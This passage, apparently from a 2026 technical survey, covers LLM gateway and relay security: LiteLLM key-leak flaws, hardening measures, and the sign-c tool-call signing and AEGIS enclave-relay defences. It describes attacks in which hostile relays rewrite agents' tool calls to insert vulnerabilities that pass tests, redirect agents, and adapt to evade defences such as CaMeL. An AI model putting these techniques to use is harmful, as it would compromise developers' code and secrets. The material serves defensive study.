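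A similar flaw had appeared two years earlier. OSV's *CVE-2024-6587* (2024) describes how a user could set the provider's address in an ordinary chat request and receive the gateway's OpenAI key. LiteLLM responded by forbidding the address parameter, but Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to Turn LiteLLM's Connection-Test Into a Key-Exfiltration Channel* explains that the check looked only at the top level of a request and missed the same parameter inside a nested group of settings. Zenity's decoy gateways recorded 2,721 attempts to abuse the address setting between April 7 and June 1, 2026, and 2,704 of them used the nested form. Those attempts could succeed only on an outdated gateway whose master key (the administrator's password) was unset or was still the example from the documentation.

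The 1.83 releases blocked the nested attack that Zenity had observed, and LiteLLM extended the list of forbidden parameters again in version 1.84.0. The September flaw showed that the checks were still incomplete. A forbidden list must include every parameter that can change the destination or the key, and the check must find each one wherever it can appear, because a single omission can leak a key. The advisory gives five such parameters as examples and lists nested fields, path values and form data as places the checks missed. Including the top level of the request, that makes 20 combinations to check, and each new feature can add more.

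With a list of permitted parameters, the gateway would copy only approved fields from the user's request, such as the messages and the maximum answer length, and take the provider's address and key from the operator's configuration. An unfamiliar parameter would have no effect, however deeply nested. If the maintainers forgot to approve a useful parameter, a feature would fail and users would complain, which is a much safer kind of mistake. The drawback is extra work whenever a provider adds an option.

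Even a permitted field can contain a dangerous value, such as a web address in place of a model name. The gateway should therefore also tie each key to its provider's address, and require users who choose another address to supply their own key. Code quoted in SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-84377*, a page labelled as AI-generated, suggests that LiteLLM's patch added checks for nested fields and for destinations written as web addresses. If so, the patch made the forbidden list more thorough but did not replace it.

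OffSeq's *CVE-2026-84377* (2026) listed no known exploitation as of December 1 and gave the flaw a medium severity score of 6.5 out of 10. That seems low for a company with large provider accounts, because the score counts only damage to the gateway, and a stolen key also works directly at the provider.

### Containing a self-hosted gateway

Four measures follow from these events, and none of them would have been enough for all of them.

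| Measure | Malicious packages | SQL injection | Redirected provider calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned and hashed packages | Keeps the malicious release out | No protection; an old pin preserves the flaw | No protection; an old pin preserves the flaw |
| Separate provider keys with spending limits | Limits the model bill; other credentials are still lost | Limits the bill for each stolen key | Limits the bill for each stolen key |
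| Outbound connections only to known providers | Blocks the upload from a restricted machine | Little protection; data can leave in the gateway's replies | Blocks most destinations an attacker could use |
| Key rotation | Makes stolen keys useless once replaced | Makes stolen keys useless once replaced | Makes stolen keys useless once replaced |

Pinning means installing a fixed version, and hashing means checking that the file is the one the operator approved. Hashing matters because an attacker may be able to move a version label, as TeamPCP did with Trivy's. PyPI also recommends a cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore releases newer than, for example, three days. A three-day cooldown would have avoided both malicious LiteLLM releases, but it can also delay a security fix. Attackers were exploiting the SQL injection within 36 hours, half that cooldown, although LiteLLM had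 released the fix before publishing its advisory. PyPI therefore advises pairing cooldowns with vulnerability scanning, so that security updates don't have to wait.

A company must set spending limits at the provider, because someone with a stolen provider key can bypass the LiteLLM gateway and the budgets it enforces for teams, users and gateway keys. Separate provider keys help less if they're all in the same database, because one SQL injection can expose them all. A company could run separate gateways for its most sensitive projects, though it would then have more servers to maintain.

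Restricting outbound connections to a list of allowed hosts is the most direct protection against the redirect flaw, and Zenity Labs recommends it. The list should name specific hosts, since allowing a cloud company's whole domain could also allow a server that an attacker rents there. In March, such a list on the gateway server would have blocked the upload to models.litellm.cloud, but many people installed LiteLLM on laptops and build machines that need wider internet access. The list also doesn't protect tool calls, because malicious code in the gateway can rewrite a response without opening a new connection. Restricting inbound connections to the company's network would have helped more against the SQL injection.

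Updating LiteLLM removes the malicious code or the flaw, but a copied key works until the operator revokes it. The operator therefore needs to replace every secret the attacker could have read, including SSH keys and database passwords. Aqua's experience shows why the old credentials should all stop working at once. Redirected calls are easy to miss because they leave no malicious file behind, and the main evidence is an unfamiliar destination in the network logs. Replacing keys on a schedule limits how long an undetected theft remains useful, though a thief can still run up a large bill before the next replacement.

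## Signing tool calls so that a relay cannot alter them

The agent runtime executes any well-formed tool call without checking that the model produced it, whether the user is a company that hosts its own LiteLLM gateway or a developer who buys tokens from a stranger. Luo and colleagues propose a design called sign-c that adds this check. The provider signs each tool call before the relay receives it, and a small program beside the agent verifies the signature before the call runs.

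Email has a similar problem, since messages pass through servers that neither the sender nor the recipient controls. Under DKIM, a 2011 standard, the sender's domain signs selected parts of a message and the recipient's server checks the signature. Luo and colleagues borrow this idea but not DKIM itself. They say it wouldn't work here because its rules for ignoring harmless changes suit email but not the way relays reformat tool calls, and because a relay could delete the signature unnoticed.

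### What the provider signs

Sign-c adds a signer in front of the model and a shim on the user's machine. The paper calls the signer a gateway, but it does a different job from LiteLLM's. The user points the agent at the shim, which passes traffic to the relay, so the agent's code doesn't have to change. The signer and the shim each hold a private key that the relay doesn't have.

A response goes through five steps:

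1. The signer reduces the response to its canonical form, which contains only the tool calls, in order, and the finish reason. Each call keeps its identifier, name and arguments. The finish reason tells the runtime why the model stopped, for example because it is waiting for a tool to run.
2. The signer computes a hash of this form, a short fingerprint that changes if the content changes. It also hashes the request that the response answers.
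3. It combines the two hashes with the session and turn numbers.
4. It signs the combination with its private key and sends the signature along with the response.
5. The shim rebuilds the combination from the response it received and the request it sent. It passes the tool calls to the agent only if everything matches.

In the paper's notation, *q* is the request, *c* is the part of the response that the runtime acts on, κ produces the canonical form, *H* is the hash function, and *s* and *t* are the session and turn. The signer signs

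$$b = \langle s,\ t,\ H(\kappa(q)),\ H(\kappa(c)) \rangle$$

and the shim accepts the response only if

$$\mathrm{Vrfy}_{pk}(b, \sigma) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad b = \langle s,\ t,\ H(\kappa(q')),\ H(\kappa(c')) \rangle$$

where σ is the signature, *pk* is the signer's public key, and *q'* and *c'* are the shim's own copies of the request and the tool calls. The first condition establishes that the provider signed *b*. The second establishes that *b* describes this exchange and not some other one. Without the session and turn, a relay could deliver a genuine call a second time, and without the request hash it could attach a genuine answer to the wrong question.

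The shim signs outgoing requests in the same way, and the signer checks them. Luo and colleagues define the canonical form in terms of tool calls and the finish reason, but a request also contains the user's message. Unless the request hash covers that message too, a relay could change the question and get a properly signed answer to it. The optional encryption layer in sign-c would prevent this by stopping the relay from reading or altering the message body.

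### A reordered field and a changed argument

Suppose the coding agent is fixing the developer's build and the model asks it to install a missing package. The provider sends this tool call:

```json
{"id": "call_1", "name": "run_command",
 "arguments": {"command": "npm install express", "timeout": 60}}
```

The relay's software stores JSON fields in a different order and removes the spaces, so the shim receives this:

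```json
{"name":"run_command","arguments":{"timeout":60,"command":"npm install express"},"id":"call_1"}
```

The bytes are different, but the identifier, tool name and arguments are the same. The shim puts the fields in canonical order and gets the same hash, *h₁*, as the signer. The session, turn and request also match, so the shim accepts the call and the runtime installs the package.

Suppose the relay replaces `express` with `other-package`. The message is still valid JSON for the same tool, and a runtime without the shim would execute it. But the changed command gives the canonical form a different hash, *h₂*. The provider signed a combination containing *h₁*, so the shim rejects the call and reports that it has changed. The relay can't sign a combination containing *h₂* without the provider's private key.

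The order of the calls also matters. If the model asks the agent to back up a file and then delete it, swapping the two calls changes the canonical form even though each call is intact.

### Signing more or less of the response

Honest relays reorder fields, change spacing and reassemble responses that arrive in pieces. Any of these changes the bytes, so it would invalidate a signature over the response exactly as the provider sent it, though such a signature would be simpler. Luo and colleagues compared choices of what to sign, using 439 pairs of original and altered responses from a coding benchmark. A signature over the raw bytes failed as soon as a relay reordered one field. Signing the model's explanatory text caused the shim to reject every reformatted response. Signatures that left out the tool calls caught no tampering.

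A rival proposal, *AEX* (Guan, 2026), signs the whole response after converting it to a standard JSON form, so changes to field order or spacing don't invalidate the signature but any other change does. An intermediary that changes the response, such as a filter that removes personal data, must sign a receipt for the change, and the client must have chosen to trust that intermediary. This could suit a company that runs its own gateway, but it is less useful to someone buying from an anonymous reseller, because they would have little reason to trust the reseller's receipts.

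AEX deals with streaming in more detail than sign-c does. Agents often receive a response in many small pieces, and AEX links these in a chain:

$$\mathrm{chain}_i = \mathrm{SHA\text{-}256}(\mathrm{chain}_{i-1} \,\|\, H_i)$$

Here *Hᵢ* is the hash of piece *i* together with its position, and ‖ joins the two values before hashing. Adding, dropping or swapping a piece changes the last value in the chain, which the provider signs. The provider can also sign checkpoints so the client can tell how much of an interrupted response is genuine. However, a relay breaks the chain even if it merely merges two pieces. Sign-c should still work after merging, since it covers only the finished tool calls, but Luo and colleagues didn't test this. Guan's tests used a local prototype and didn't include relays in commercial use.

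### Pinned keys and missing signatures

A signature doesn't protect the agent if the relay can remove it and the agent still accepts the response. Most responses today are unsigned, so a runtime can't treat every missing signature as an attack. It needs a list of the providers that sign, obtained beforehand from a source other than the relay.

Sign-c therefore pins the provider's public key to the route, along with a rule that responses on that route must be signed. The shim can get both over a direct connection to the provider's own website. For people who use a relay because they can't reach the provider, the shim's signed installation package includes the key and the rule. Browsers similarly ship with a list of sites that they must contact only over an encrypted connection.

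With the key pinned, a response is rejected if the relay deletes the signature, forges one or claims that the provider doesn't sign. The relay can still refuse to forward anything, but the user will notice that the agent has stopped working.

According to the paper, signing also stops a relay from sending the request to a different model, because the key wouldn't match. This defense works if the substitute comes from another provider. But the signed combination leaves out the model's identity, and Luo and colleagues say a provider needs only one key pair. A relay that charged for a provider's most expensive model and used its cheapest would therefore seem to pass, unless the provider had a separate key for each model. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* describes a signed response from the 428-relay study that avoids this by including the model's name.

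Pinning also moves some trust to the shim. Luo and colleagues warn that users who get the shim from the relay's operator need an independent way to check it. Even a shim from an honest project is one more program that sees every request, and the LiteLLM attacks showed that such packages can be compromised.

### Insecure patches that pass their tests

To find out what a relay can do when tool calls are unsigned, Luo and colleagues ran a hostile one between coding agents and five models. Three were proprietary (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), and anyone can download the other two (MiniMax-M2.5 and GLM-5.1). The relay used New API, the widely used open-source template. The agents' main task was to fix real bugs in Django, a framework for building websites. Of 18 bug reports, 12 allowed the relay to insert a security flaw reliably, which gave 60 instances across the five models.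 The researchers ran each patch against the project's public tests, which a developer would see, and a hidden security test.

The hidden test failed in 69.0% of instances with the hostile relay (95% confidence interval 57.6% to 77.4%). With an honest relay it failed in 10.5%, since models sometimes write insecure code unaided. No whole number out of 60 gives 69.0%, but 40 out of 58 does. The paper elsewhere counts 58 altered Django patches, so two instances may have dropped out.

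The relay defeated the security test in 69.0% of cases, but only 51.7% of the patches from the hostile relay passed the public tests. The share that passed those tests and was also insecure is therefore between 20.7% and 51.7%, which is still a lot. The paper's introduction says the 69.0% came "with public tests still passing", which can't be literally true. The public tests gave little warning, because the pass rate with an honest relay was not much higher, at 61.0% in the paper's text or 58.1% in its table.

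The paper does give the combined figure for APPS, a larger collection of programming exercises from which each model attempted 100 problems. Of the solutions that passed the public tests, 99.7% contained the weakness the relay had inserted, compared with none when the relay was honest. The pass rate fell only from 65.4% to 62.4%. APPS is better evidence than Django that ordinary tests don't detect this kind of change, but Django is the better guide to real harm because its bugs come from software that people use.

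In a separate case study with Claude Code, the relay changed one line of a Django fix, which removed a protection against malicious scripts in web pages. The unit tests passed with all five models, and the agent reported a verified fix. With sign-c on, the shim discarded the altered edit before the agent could apply it.

### Results on general agents

The researchers also tested agents on other kinds of work, using the Agent Security Bench (ASB), which gives agents ten roles in different fields. The relay redirected the agent on an average of 89.1% of ASB tasks across the five models, with rates ranging from 61.9% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 99.4% for MiniMax-M2.5. Direct prompt injection succeeded on 42.6%.

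Luo and colleagues warn that their figures for a hostile relay and for prompt injection are not directly comparable, although the paper's introduction puts them side by side and the relay's is about twice as high. Prompt injection has to persuade a model that its developers trained to resist, while the relay makes its change after the model has answered. The gap shows that the training doesn't protect against a relay, but it doesn't measure which attack a user is more likely to meet. Far more people can put text on a web page than can run a relay.

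AgentDojo, the other benchmark, has four task suites covering banking, office work, Slack messages and travel. Luo and colleagues used it to compare sign-c with existing defences, testing them all with Claude Opus 4.6.

| Defence | Relay's attack succeeded | User's tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 87.2% (without an attack) |
| Delimiter: mark tool results as data | 52.9% | 71.9% |
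| Sandwich: repeat the user's request after tool results | 52.0% | 69.1% |
| KAD: test whether the model still follows a known instruction | 45.6% | 48.3% |
| CaMeL, after the relay adapted to it | 50.1% | 37.9% |
| sign-c | 0.0% | 80.9% |

CaMeL is the most ambitious of the older defences. One model, which is given only the user's request, writes a short program for the task. A second model reads untrusted material such as emails but can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from, so an instruction hidden in an email can't add a step to the plan. The design is strong against prompt injection, and at first it also worked well against the relay, holding it to 14.5%.

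The program itself reaches the interpreter through the relay, and CaMeL treats it as the trusted plan but cannot check who wrote it. When the researchers adapted their relay to CaMeL's format, the attack's success rate rose to 50.1%. CaMeL also made the agent much less useful in this test, and the agent completed none of the travel tasks.

Content checks had the same weakness in coding, where the best detector caught only 30% of the altered APPS solutions and 9% of the altered Django patches.

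Performance on AgentDojo also dropped with Sign-c, though by less. Task completion fell from 95.2% to 76.2% on the Slack suite and from 81.2% to 75.0% on the banking suite, with no change on the other two. The percentages fit suites of 21 and 16 tasks, so the losses are probably four Slack tasks and one banking task. The shim never rejected an honest response in these tests, so excessive strictness doesn't explain the losses. Losses of this size could be due to chance or to tasks that stalled when the shim discarded an altered call.

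### Rejections and delay

The shim rejected every altered response that the researchers replayed through it, 353 from APPS and 58 from Django. A sound signature scheme should do this, since a relay without the key can't produce a valid signature. The rate of false rejections was much less certain in advance, and it matters because developers would turn off a shim that regularly blocked legitimate work.

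Sign-c blocked none of 694 honest AgentDojo responses and none of the unaltered coding originals. Zero in 694 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4%, or nearly one interruption in a session of 200 calls. More importantly, the only changes to the honest traffic were reordered fields and different spacing. Luo and colleagues say that they didn't test reassembled streams or conversion between providers' formats. Relays routinely do both, and a format conversion might well rename an identifier or the finish reason. The main thing to establish before anyone relies on sign-c is whether the canonical form survives such a conversion.

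Signing, verification and encryption added a median of 2.97 milliseconds per call, too little to be an obstacle. This was 0.0167% of the 17.8 seconds the model typically took to respond. The percentage is small partly because the model was slow, but it would be only about 0.3% even for a one-second response.

### What a valid signature leaves open

Signing a message does not hide its contents, so the relay can still copy passwords from the developer's requests. Sign-c has a separate encryption layer that leaves only routing fields, such as the model's name, readable. The encryption ends at the signer rather than at the model, so the user has to trust whoever runs the signer. Xie and colleagues instead address the problem by running the relay inside a hardware enclave.

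Sign-c also leaves the model's prose unsigned. The runtime doesn't execute prose, but people read it, and a relay could still add a sentence advising the developer to change a setting. Some agents, such as CaMeL, execute code that arrives in the body of the response instead of as a tool call. Combining CaMeL with sign-c would first require extending the canonical form to cover that code. Luo and colleagues say the design allows this, but they haven't built it.

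The signature ties a tool call to a provider but doesn't show that the call is safe. If a poisoned web page leads the model to delete a file, the provider will sign the deletion, and a hostile provider would sign its own hostile output. Guan states the same limit for AEX, where a malicious signer can attest to anything. The malicious LiteLLM release in October also had a valid signature.

### Signed responses in late 2026

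A single provider can adopt sign-c without waiting for the rest of the industry. Luo and colleagues say a single user can too, but although a user can install the shim alone, it has nothing to verify until the provider signs. In the experiments, the researchers ran the signer themselves, on the same relay installation as the attack.

Whether any large provider signs tool calls depends on what counts as a signature. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveyed Anthropic, AWS, Google and OpenAI in September. It rates tool-call signing as "currently deployable", though a second rater placed it one step lower, and credits Anthropic and Google with offering it. According to the survey, OpenAI enforces the structure of tool calls and AWS keeps audit logs, but neither signs individual calls.

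Anthropic's and Google's signatures serve a different purpose from sign-c's. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes a signature on the model's reasoning, which Anthropic's servers verify when the agent sends the reasoning back. AWS's *Thinking encryption* adds that the signature field contains the reasoning in encrypted form. Google's approach is closer to sign-c's because it attaches signatures to tool calls, and Gemini 3 rejects a follow-up request that lacks a required one. But Google's *Thought signatures* describes these too as encrypted reasoning for Google's own servers. If the model makes several calls at once, only the first carries a signature, and Google documents placeholder values that skip the check.

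In both systems the provider checks what comes back to it. A relay's change does its damage when the user's runtime runs the altered tool call, and neither system gives the runtime a way to check the call first. Ansari acknowledges that his rating covers only the provider's own check, and that signatures others could verify would need further specification. His survey is therefore consistent with what Liu and colleagues found in April, that no major provider had deployed what a client needs to make that check.

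Some smaller services offer signatures that customers can verify. Phala's *Verify signature* documents signed receipts from a service that uses hardware enclaves. The receipts cover the exact bytes of the request and response, so verification would fail if a relay reformatted the traffic. Eigen Labs' *Verify Signature* describes a signature over the model's name, the prompt and the text of the answer. The common OpenAI format puts tool calls in a separate field from the text, so this signature appears not to cover the calls that an agent executes.

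There is no settled standard either. Individuals have submitted several proposals to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, but anyone can submit such a draft, and it expires after about six months unless renewed. *The AIDP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (Flores, 2026) proposes a provider signature that travels separately from the response and identifies the model. *AIR v1* (2026) defines signed receipts for models that run inside enclaves. *Agent Route Origin Authorization (AgentROA)* (Michalak, 2026) focuses on signed policies and records of what an agent did, but expired in October. In July, Faibish was still arguing in *The Case for an IETF Working Group on Large Language Model Security* (2026) that the IETF should set up a group to work on such problems.

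Providers may be slow to sign tool calls, because many relays exist to get around their prices and regional restrictions, and a provider gains little by making those relays safer. Large customers with their own gateways give providers a better reason to sign, since a signature would also protect those customers if someone compromised the gateway.

A provider would need to do only modest technical work. Luo and colleagues suggest putting the signature in a single response header and publishing the key on the provider's website. But their proposed signature covers only the hash of the tool calls, without the session, turn or request that sign-c includes. A relay could replay a genuine signed call from an earlier exchange, so a provider that adopts the idea should also sign the session, turn and request.

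## Running the relay inside a hardware enclave

A developer can protect tool calls from the relay even if the provider doesn't sign them, but the relay's operator has to cooperate. AEGIS, a design Xie and colleagues published in June 2026, moves the part of the relay that handles plaintext into a hardware enclave, where the operator can't read or change it. The provider receives an ordinary request and doesn't need to install or sign anything.

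### Enclaves, measurements and attestation

Schneier notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that encryption protects data in storage and in transit, but not while it is in use. A relay has to decrypt the text before it can forward it. An enclave is an isolated region of a computer where a program can do this without letting the machine's owner read or change anything inside, even if the owner has full control of the operating system.

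A remote user also needs to know which program is running inside the enclave. When the platform loads a program into an enclave, it computes a measurement, a cryptographic hash of the exact image. The platform then issues an attestation, a statement of the measurement with a signature that the user can trace to the platform's vendor. The enclave can add its own data to the statement, and AEGIS adds the hash of the enclave's TLS certificate. Without that hash, the operator could present a genuine attestation from an enclave while the user's connection ended somewhere else.

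AEGIS runs on AWS Nitro Enclaves, an Amazon cloud service that sets aside part of a rented virtual machine as a separate one. The relay's operator controls the rented machine, and the enclave can communicate only through it. Amazon's hypervisor, the software that keeps virtual machines apart, enforces the isolation. Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024) lists the hypervisor among the things a user must trust, so Xie and colleagues' general description of enclaves as closed even to the hypervisor doesn't fit the platform they chose. AEGIS on Nitro protects the developer from the relay's operator, but she still has to trust Amazon.

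### Connecting a measurement to source code

A measurement is useful only if the user knows what source code produced it. In AEGIS, the operator publishes a signed manifest of the relay's source, build instructions and resulting measurement, and enters it in a public append-only log.

The developer, or her coding agent, reads the source and rebuilds it. The build is reproducible, meaning the same source always produces the same image, so her measurement should match the published one. If it does, and the log contains the manifest, she pins the measurement in her sidecar. The sidecar is a small program between the agent and the relay, in the same position as the shim in sign-c.

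The log makes it hard for an operator to give one customer a special build that nobody else can inspect. A single customer can't confirm that everyone else sees the same log, so this protection also depends on outside parties who monitor the log.

### One request through the enclave

Suppose the developer's agent sends its request to fix the build through AEGIS:

1. The sidecar connects to the enclave and sends a nonce, a random number that it uses only once.
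2. The enclave returns an attestation containing its measurement, the nonce and the hash of its certificate.
3. The sidecar checks the platform's signature, confirms that debugging is off, and compares the three values with the ones it expects. If any check fails, it sends nothing.
4. If all the checks pass, the sidecar sends the request and the developer's relay key over the encrypted connection. The host carries this traffic but can't decrypt it.
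5. The enclave passes the relay key to the host, which approves it and replies with a provider key and the names of a provider and a route.
6. The enclave looks up the route in a list of addresses that is part of its measured code. It sends the request's text there unchanged, with the provider key in place of the relay key.
7. The enclave returns the response unchanged, piece by piece, and reports only token counts, status and latency to the host.

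The sidecar verifies the enclave before it sends any text. A later check could reveal a bad relay, but only after the relay had read the developer's passwords. The encrypted connection also protects each piece of a streamed response as it arrives. This matters because an agent may act on a tool call before the response is complete. If the host cuts the stream short, the end marker never arrives, so the client can tell that the response is incomplete.

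### What stays on the host

The host still handles authentication, account selection, scheduling, billing and management, and stores the provider keys. The two kinds of control message it exchanges with the enclave have 18 fields in total, none of which can hold a network address or any of the request's text.

| Boundary | What crosses it | What never crosses it |
|---|---|---|
| Sidecar to enclave | The request and relay key, after verification | Plaintext before verification |
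| Enclave to host, before forwarding | Relay key; model, platform and session labels; accounts that have failed | The request's text; any destination |
| Host to enclave | Names of the provider, route and account; a billing label; provider key | An address; an instruction to change the text |
| Enclave to provider | The unchanged text; provider key; permitted headers | Relay key; a destination the host made up |
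| Enclave to host, after forwarding | Token counts, status, latency | Prompts, answers and tool content |

AEGIS leaves the provider keys on the host, so it wouldn't have protected a company whose keys attackers read from LiteLLM's database. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (Wang and Tian, 2026) describes a relay that addresses this. The owner of a provider account encrypts the account's key for a verified enclave, which keeps it only in memory, so the owner has to upload it again after every restart.

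### The guarantees and what still leaks

Xie and colleagues express confidentiality as a guessing game. The hostile host chooses two requests, the client sends one of them at random, and the host guesses which one from everything it can observe. If β is the client's choice and β′ is the host's guess, then

$$\left|\Pr[\beta' = \beta] - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| \le \mathrm{negl}(\lambda)$$

where negl(λ) becomes vanishingly small as the security parameter λ, roughly the length of the keys, increases. In other words, the host does hardly better than a coin toss. The game allows only pairs of requests that give the host the same side information, such as length, so it doesn't promise to hide that information.

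The destination guarantee is that a plaintext request never goes to a provider address outside the enclave's list. The faithful-relay guarantee is that the provider receives exactly the request the client sent, and the client accepts exactly the response the provider returned. The host can make a request fail, but it can't get the client to accept an altered response.

The proofs assume that the relay's code behaves as intended. For example, the confidentiality proof assumes that the code never reveals the request's text in a log entry or error message. The evidence for these assumptions comes from tests and the source audit, and Xie and colleagues leave a full machine-checked proof to future work.

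Even if the code is perfect, the host learns the length of each request and response, the timing of each piece, the token counts, the account and the provider. Xie and colleagues cite earlier work that reconstructed text from the sizes and timing of encrypted pieces of streamed answers. A relay operator can do this more easily than an outside eavesdropper, since all the traffic crosses its machine and it can use its own accounts to generate training examples. Padding inside the enclave would hide the sizes, but AEGIS doesn't yet include it.

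The paper doesn't list the provider's own records as a possible leak. The operator owns the provider accounts, so if a provider lets account holders look up past requests, the operator could read the developer's text there without attacking the enclave. The proofs don't rule this out because they assume the provider is honest and cover only what the host can observe. Customers should check what each listed provider shows its account holders before relying on AEGIS to hide secrets.

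The protection also depends on where the enclave sends requests. One of the prototype's three destinations is OpenRouter, itself a relay that reads plaintext. In a chain of resellers like those in the 428-relay study, an enclave at one relay would pass the plaintext to the next. Xie and colleagues describe an extension that forwards only to other attested relays, but they haven't built it.

### Testing AEGIS against a hostile host

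Xie and colleagues tried all four attacks from the 428-relay study on an ordinary relay and on AEGIS. All four succeeded on the ordinary relay, and AEGIS blocked them all. This was expected, because the host in AEGIS never holds the text it would need to read or alter. The result is therefore a check that the software follows the design, not a detection rate.

In tests of the boundary, the enclave refused a request when the host named an unknown provider, and it didn't follow an upstream server's redirect to an attacker's address. The researchers also captured the host's network traffic during a live streamed response and found only ciphertext.

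Further adaptive tests looked for any influence the host still had. The host can select only among audited destinations, and the prototype has three valid combinations of provider and route, so its choice carries at most log₂ 3, or 1.58, bits per request. When the host's metadata named a different model from the one in the request, the enclave forwarded the request unchanged, so the operator can't swap an expensive model for a cheaper one from the same provider, a substitution that sign-c's signature doesn't seem to prevent. In another test, the researchers changed the enclave's certificate after the sidecar had verified it, and the connection failed before the new endpoint handled any requests.

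The researchers also checked a simplified model of the protocol with ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on security protocols. All the properties held. They then made six weaker versions, each missing one check, and some of the proofs failed in every version. This is good evidence that each check is necessary, though the model assumes ideal cryptography and leaves out timing.

AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request. The same relay code running outside an enclave added 3.7 milliseconds, so the enclave and sidecar account for 2.0 milliseconds of the delay. These figures come from tests with a local stand-in for the provider and a separate enclave image built for benchmarking. The delay grew to 52 milliseconds for a one-megabyte request and 183 milliseconds for four megabytes. Coding agents usually resend the conversation with each request, so the delay would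 grow over a long session. It would still be small compared with a model call, which takes about a second. With real providers, all 100 requests to each of the three services succeeded.

### Auditing 851 lines

Attestation proves which code is running, but the developer still has to decide whether to trust that code. The relay's trusted path has 851 lines of code in five files, few enough for one person to read. By a broader count, AEGIS has 1,236 lines and OpenGradient's enclave gateway, which also handles provider selection and payments, has 10,434.

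Xie and colleagues ran a pilot to see whether coding agents could do the audit. They planted ten violations of the relay's rules in a small test program. Claude Code found all ten, Codex found eight, and neither raised a false alarm on the clean version. Codex missed two flaws of a kind that a dishonest operator might well choose: a mismatch between a destination's host and path, and a flaw that let the host control the model named in the request.

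A test with ten planted mistakes gives little evidence of how well the agents would catch one that an author had worked to hide. Xie and colleagues don't claim otherwise, and treat the pilot as calibration. A developer would also need to run the audit outside the relay she is auditing, since its operator could rewrite the agent's verdict. This makes the audit harder for people who use a relay because they can't reach the provider directly.

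The enclave also contains a Linux system and a networking toolkit in addition to the 851 lines. Trail of Bits advises treating an enclave as fully compromised if any component is compromised. Xie and colleagues reply that the shared parts have fixed versions, so the community needs to audit them only once. That is reasonable, but if a shared build tool were malicious, every rebuild would produce the same bad measurement, and comparing measurements would not detect the problem.

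Every change to the relay's core gives it a new measurement and requires another audit. Users who don't want to rebuild the relay can accept any new measurement signed by a key they trust. They then rely on whoever holds the key, because a signature doesn't show that anyone has audited the new code.

### Attacks on enclave hardware

Xie and colleagues exclude physical attacks and hardware side channels (leaks through effects such as timing or memory access) from their threat model. According to *TDXRay* (2026), a study of Intel's TDX enclaves, most deployments of such enclaves also exclude side channels that arise inside the processor. Recent attacks show that these exclusions leave out substantial risks.

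In 2025 researchers disclosed two physical attacks on enclaves, TEE.fail and Battering RAM. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that both use a device inserted between a memory module and its slot. Current enclaves produce the same ciphertext each time they encrypt the same data at the same memory address, and both attacks exploit this repetition to extract secrets. Preventing this repetition requires changes to the processor's encryption hardware.

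Some attacks recover the keys that attestation depends on. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that TEE.fail can extract the key that certifies attestations on Intel TDX. The paper also presents a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that recovers the seed of the chip's attestation key. An attacker with such a key could sign an attestation for code that no enclave is running, and a client that relied on that attestation would release its secrets to the attacker.

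None of these attacks targeted Nitro. AEGIS also benefits from running in Amazon's data centres, where the relay's operator can't open the machine. *TEE Anchor* notes that closely guarded sites are more resistant to physical attacks. The same design would be much weaker on an operator's own Intel or AMD server, because the adversary would have physical access to the machine.

Many of the assurances about Nitro's security come from Amazon. Amazon says that L1TF Reloaded, an attack in which one virtual machine reads another's data, doesn't affect customer data on Nitro (The Hacker News, 2025). An AWS presentation (2026) lists an outside review from 2023 and formally verified isolation between virtual machines from 2026.

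Trail of Bits warns that an enclave may share a processor cache with its host, which could leak information through timing, though it says it is debatable whether such an attack is practical. In Xie and colleagues' tests, the enclave had one of the machine's eight physical cores, so it may well have shared a cache with the hostile host. Giving the enclave a separate group of cores would prevent cache sharing but would cost more.

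Unmitigated Risk (2026), a blog whose author supports hardware enclaves, argues that the list of known enclave vulnerabilities grows every year and that the attestation infrastructure doesn't work at scale. These problems are a good reason not to make an enclave the only protection for a company's most valuable secrets, but they don't justify choosing a plaintext relay, whose operator can read everything without any attack.

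### Other attested gateways

AEGIS is a research prototype, but similar services exist. OpenGradient runs its gateway on Nitro and puts a separate relay in front of it. The relay can't read the text it forwards, and it hides the user's network address from the enclave, where the text is readable. This hides the user's identity from the model provider, which AEGIS isn't designed to do, but only if the relay's and gateway's operators don't share data.

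Xie and colleagues criticise OpenGradient's design because the client verifies the enclave only after sending its request. According to OpenGradient's documentation, however, clients encrypt their requests with keys from a registry that checks attestations. Some verification therefore seems to happen before the request is sent, but the client depends on the registry to do it.

Phala's *Private AI Gateway* (2026) describes a service that uses attested encryption keys, checks the route to the model, and stops forwarding when a check fails. These are the company's own claims. The service is built around models that also run in enclaves, which removes the plaintext step at the relay but limits the choice of models.

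Wang and Tian point out that an enclave's measurement identifies the program but doesn't show which route the client authorized for a particular request. In their design, the client sends a contract with each request, which might require provider A and allow provider B only if A times out. The enclave follows the contract, then signs a record of the route and the expected charge. The client rejects the result if the request went straight to B.

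This puts more logic inside the enclave, which makes the audit harder. The signed record also contains a hash of the request, so someone who suspects the request was one of two known texts could hash both and see which matches. Wang and Tian completed 30 live requests on Nitro, but each contract allowed only one route. They tested the fallback rules only with simulated providers.

### Enclaves compared with signatures

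AEGIS and sign-c both prevent a relay from altering tool calls unnoticed, but they require different people to act.

| | AEGIS | sign-c |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | The relay's operator and the user | The provider and the user |
| What the relay's operator can read | Length, timing, token counts, account and provider | Everything, unless the optional encryption layer is on |
| What the design protects from changes | The whole text of requests and responses | Tool calls and the finish reason |
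| What the user must trust | The enclave platform, the audited relay code, the sidecar and the provider | The provider's signing key, the shim and the provider |

Wu and colleagues note that designs of this kind need support from a provider or a forwarding component. A seller who profits from reading customers' traffic won't install AEGIS. An honest operator could use it to attract customers, since they can check the operator's claim. A company that runs its own gateway could adopt AEGIS more easily, because it controls the relay and doesn't have to wait for a provider. AEGIS would protect the company's prompts and tool calls, but not its provider keys, from an intruder on the host.

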